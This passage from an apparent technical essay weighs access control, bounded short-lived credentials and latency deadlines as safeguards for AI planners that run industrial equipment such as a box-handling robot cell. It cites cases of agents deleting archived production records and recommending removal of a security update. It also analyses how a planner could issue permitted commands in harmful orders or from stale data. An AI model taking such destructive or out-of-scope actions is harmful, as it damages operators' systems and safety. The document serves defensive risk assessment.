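| Boxes in the wrong order | Help if the permission states the order | Prevent it if the routine fixes the order | No effect | Detects it if someone has defined the right order |
| Editing a program while unloading | Prevent it | Prevent it if routines are the planner's only commands | No effect | Detects the change |

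Issuing permitted commands in the wrong order is the hardest of these harms to deal with, although it sounds the least serious. All three safeguards that could help work only if someone has written down the right order beforehand. If the operator knew the order but didn't mention it, the system has no record of it and the planner can violate it.

### How much access control can do

Writers on industrial AI agents disagree about how much protection access control provides. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a column in Manufacturing Business Technology, calls it the most effective safeguard and recommends least privilege, roles and network zones from IEC 62443. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run industrial equipment.) The column is about AI tools that engineers install on their own laptops, which inherit all of the engineer's permissions. Access control can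 achieve a lot there because nobody has yet restricted the tools.

This advice would prevent the harm in only one of the column's two scenarios. In the first, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and it deletes archived production records on a shared drive. A separate account without the right to delete files there would have prevented the loss. In the second, a technician who can't connect to a remote system asks an agent for help. The agent recommends removing a recent update, and the technician does so, which also removes the fix for a serious security flaw. The agent needed no permission to cause this harm, because the technician had the right to remove the update and followed the agent's recommendation.

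Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, goes further and treats authorization as part of the safety system for agents that control physical equipment. Kolhe would issue credentials for one operation at a time, have them expire after 5 to 60 minutes, and revoke them when circumstances change. An agent at a water treatment plant would have explicit limits on reservoir level and pressure, and would have to refer anything outside them to a person. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity and access management, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

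These bounds would stop an agent from raising the pressure above its maximum, but not from holding it just below the maximum all day or swinging it between the two ends of the permitted range. Kolhe's sample credential is broader than the water example because it grants permission to write to an actuator ("actuator:write") without limiting the value. In the example cell, a credential like that would let the planner declare either 2 kg or 10 kg unless the gateway checked the value separately.

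Ali and colleagues note that an authenticated command can still be unsafe if it is stale, if the software computed it from corrupted data, or if it comes from an authorized cloud service that an attacker has taken over. A command with a valid signature may also be impossible to carry out, for example because the box is out of reach.

They express the problem of stale commands as a deadline:

*t*<sub>sense</sub> + *t*<sub>up</sub> + *t*<sub>solve</sub> + *t*<sub>down</sub> + *t*<sub>apply</sub> ≤ *T*

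The terms are the times needed to take the reading, send it to the cloud, compute an answer, send the answer back and start the action. *T* is the time available for the decision. If the cell's planner runs in the cloud and these steps take 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds, the total is 1.1 seconds, just within the 1.2 seconds between commands. On a busy evening, the model might take 4 seconds to compute an answer, which brings the total to 4.5 seconds. During that time, a box slides 80 mm into the gap that the previous one left. The planner's command is still within the task permission, but it sends the gripper to where the box used to be.

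When a system cannot reliably meet the deadline, Ali and colleagues recommend using the cloud's answer only as guidance for a local controller, which can reject it and fall back on a tested behaviour. They would always keep emergency stops and collision avoidance local or nearby. For the sliding box, the gateway could refuse any movement based on an image whose camera timestamp is more than 1.2 seconds old.

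Part of the disagreement is about words. Ali and colleagues describe authentication, which proves who sent a command, while Kolhe means authorization with bounds and an expiry time. The gateway's full rule also checks the robot's state, and with the age limit it would catch the stale command. Each such condition makes Kolhe's position more convincing, because it makes more unsafe commands unauthorized. But someone has to think of each condition first, and the sensors have to be able to check it. The gateway can check whether the conveyor is free, but not whether the base of a box is about to tear or whether the operator cares about the order.

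A risk assessment for the cell should therefore treat permissions as a limit on the damage the planner can do, not as evidence of its good judgement. The integrator can assume that the planner will eventually send each permitted command at the worst permitted moment, with the worst permitted value, many times in a row. Repeated pauses would slow the night's work, while a wrong payload setting could make the arm move too fast beside an engineer.
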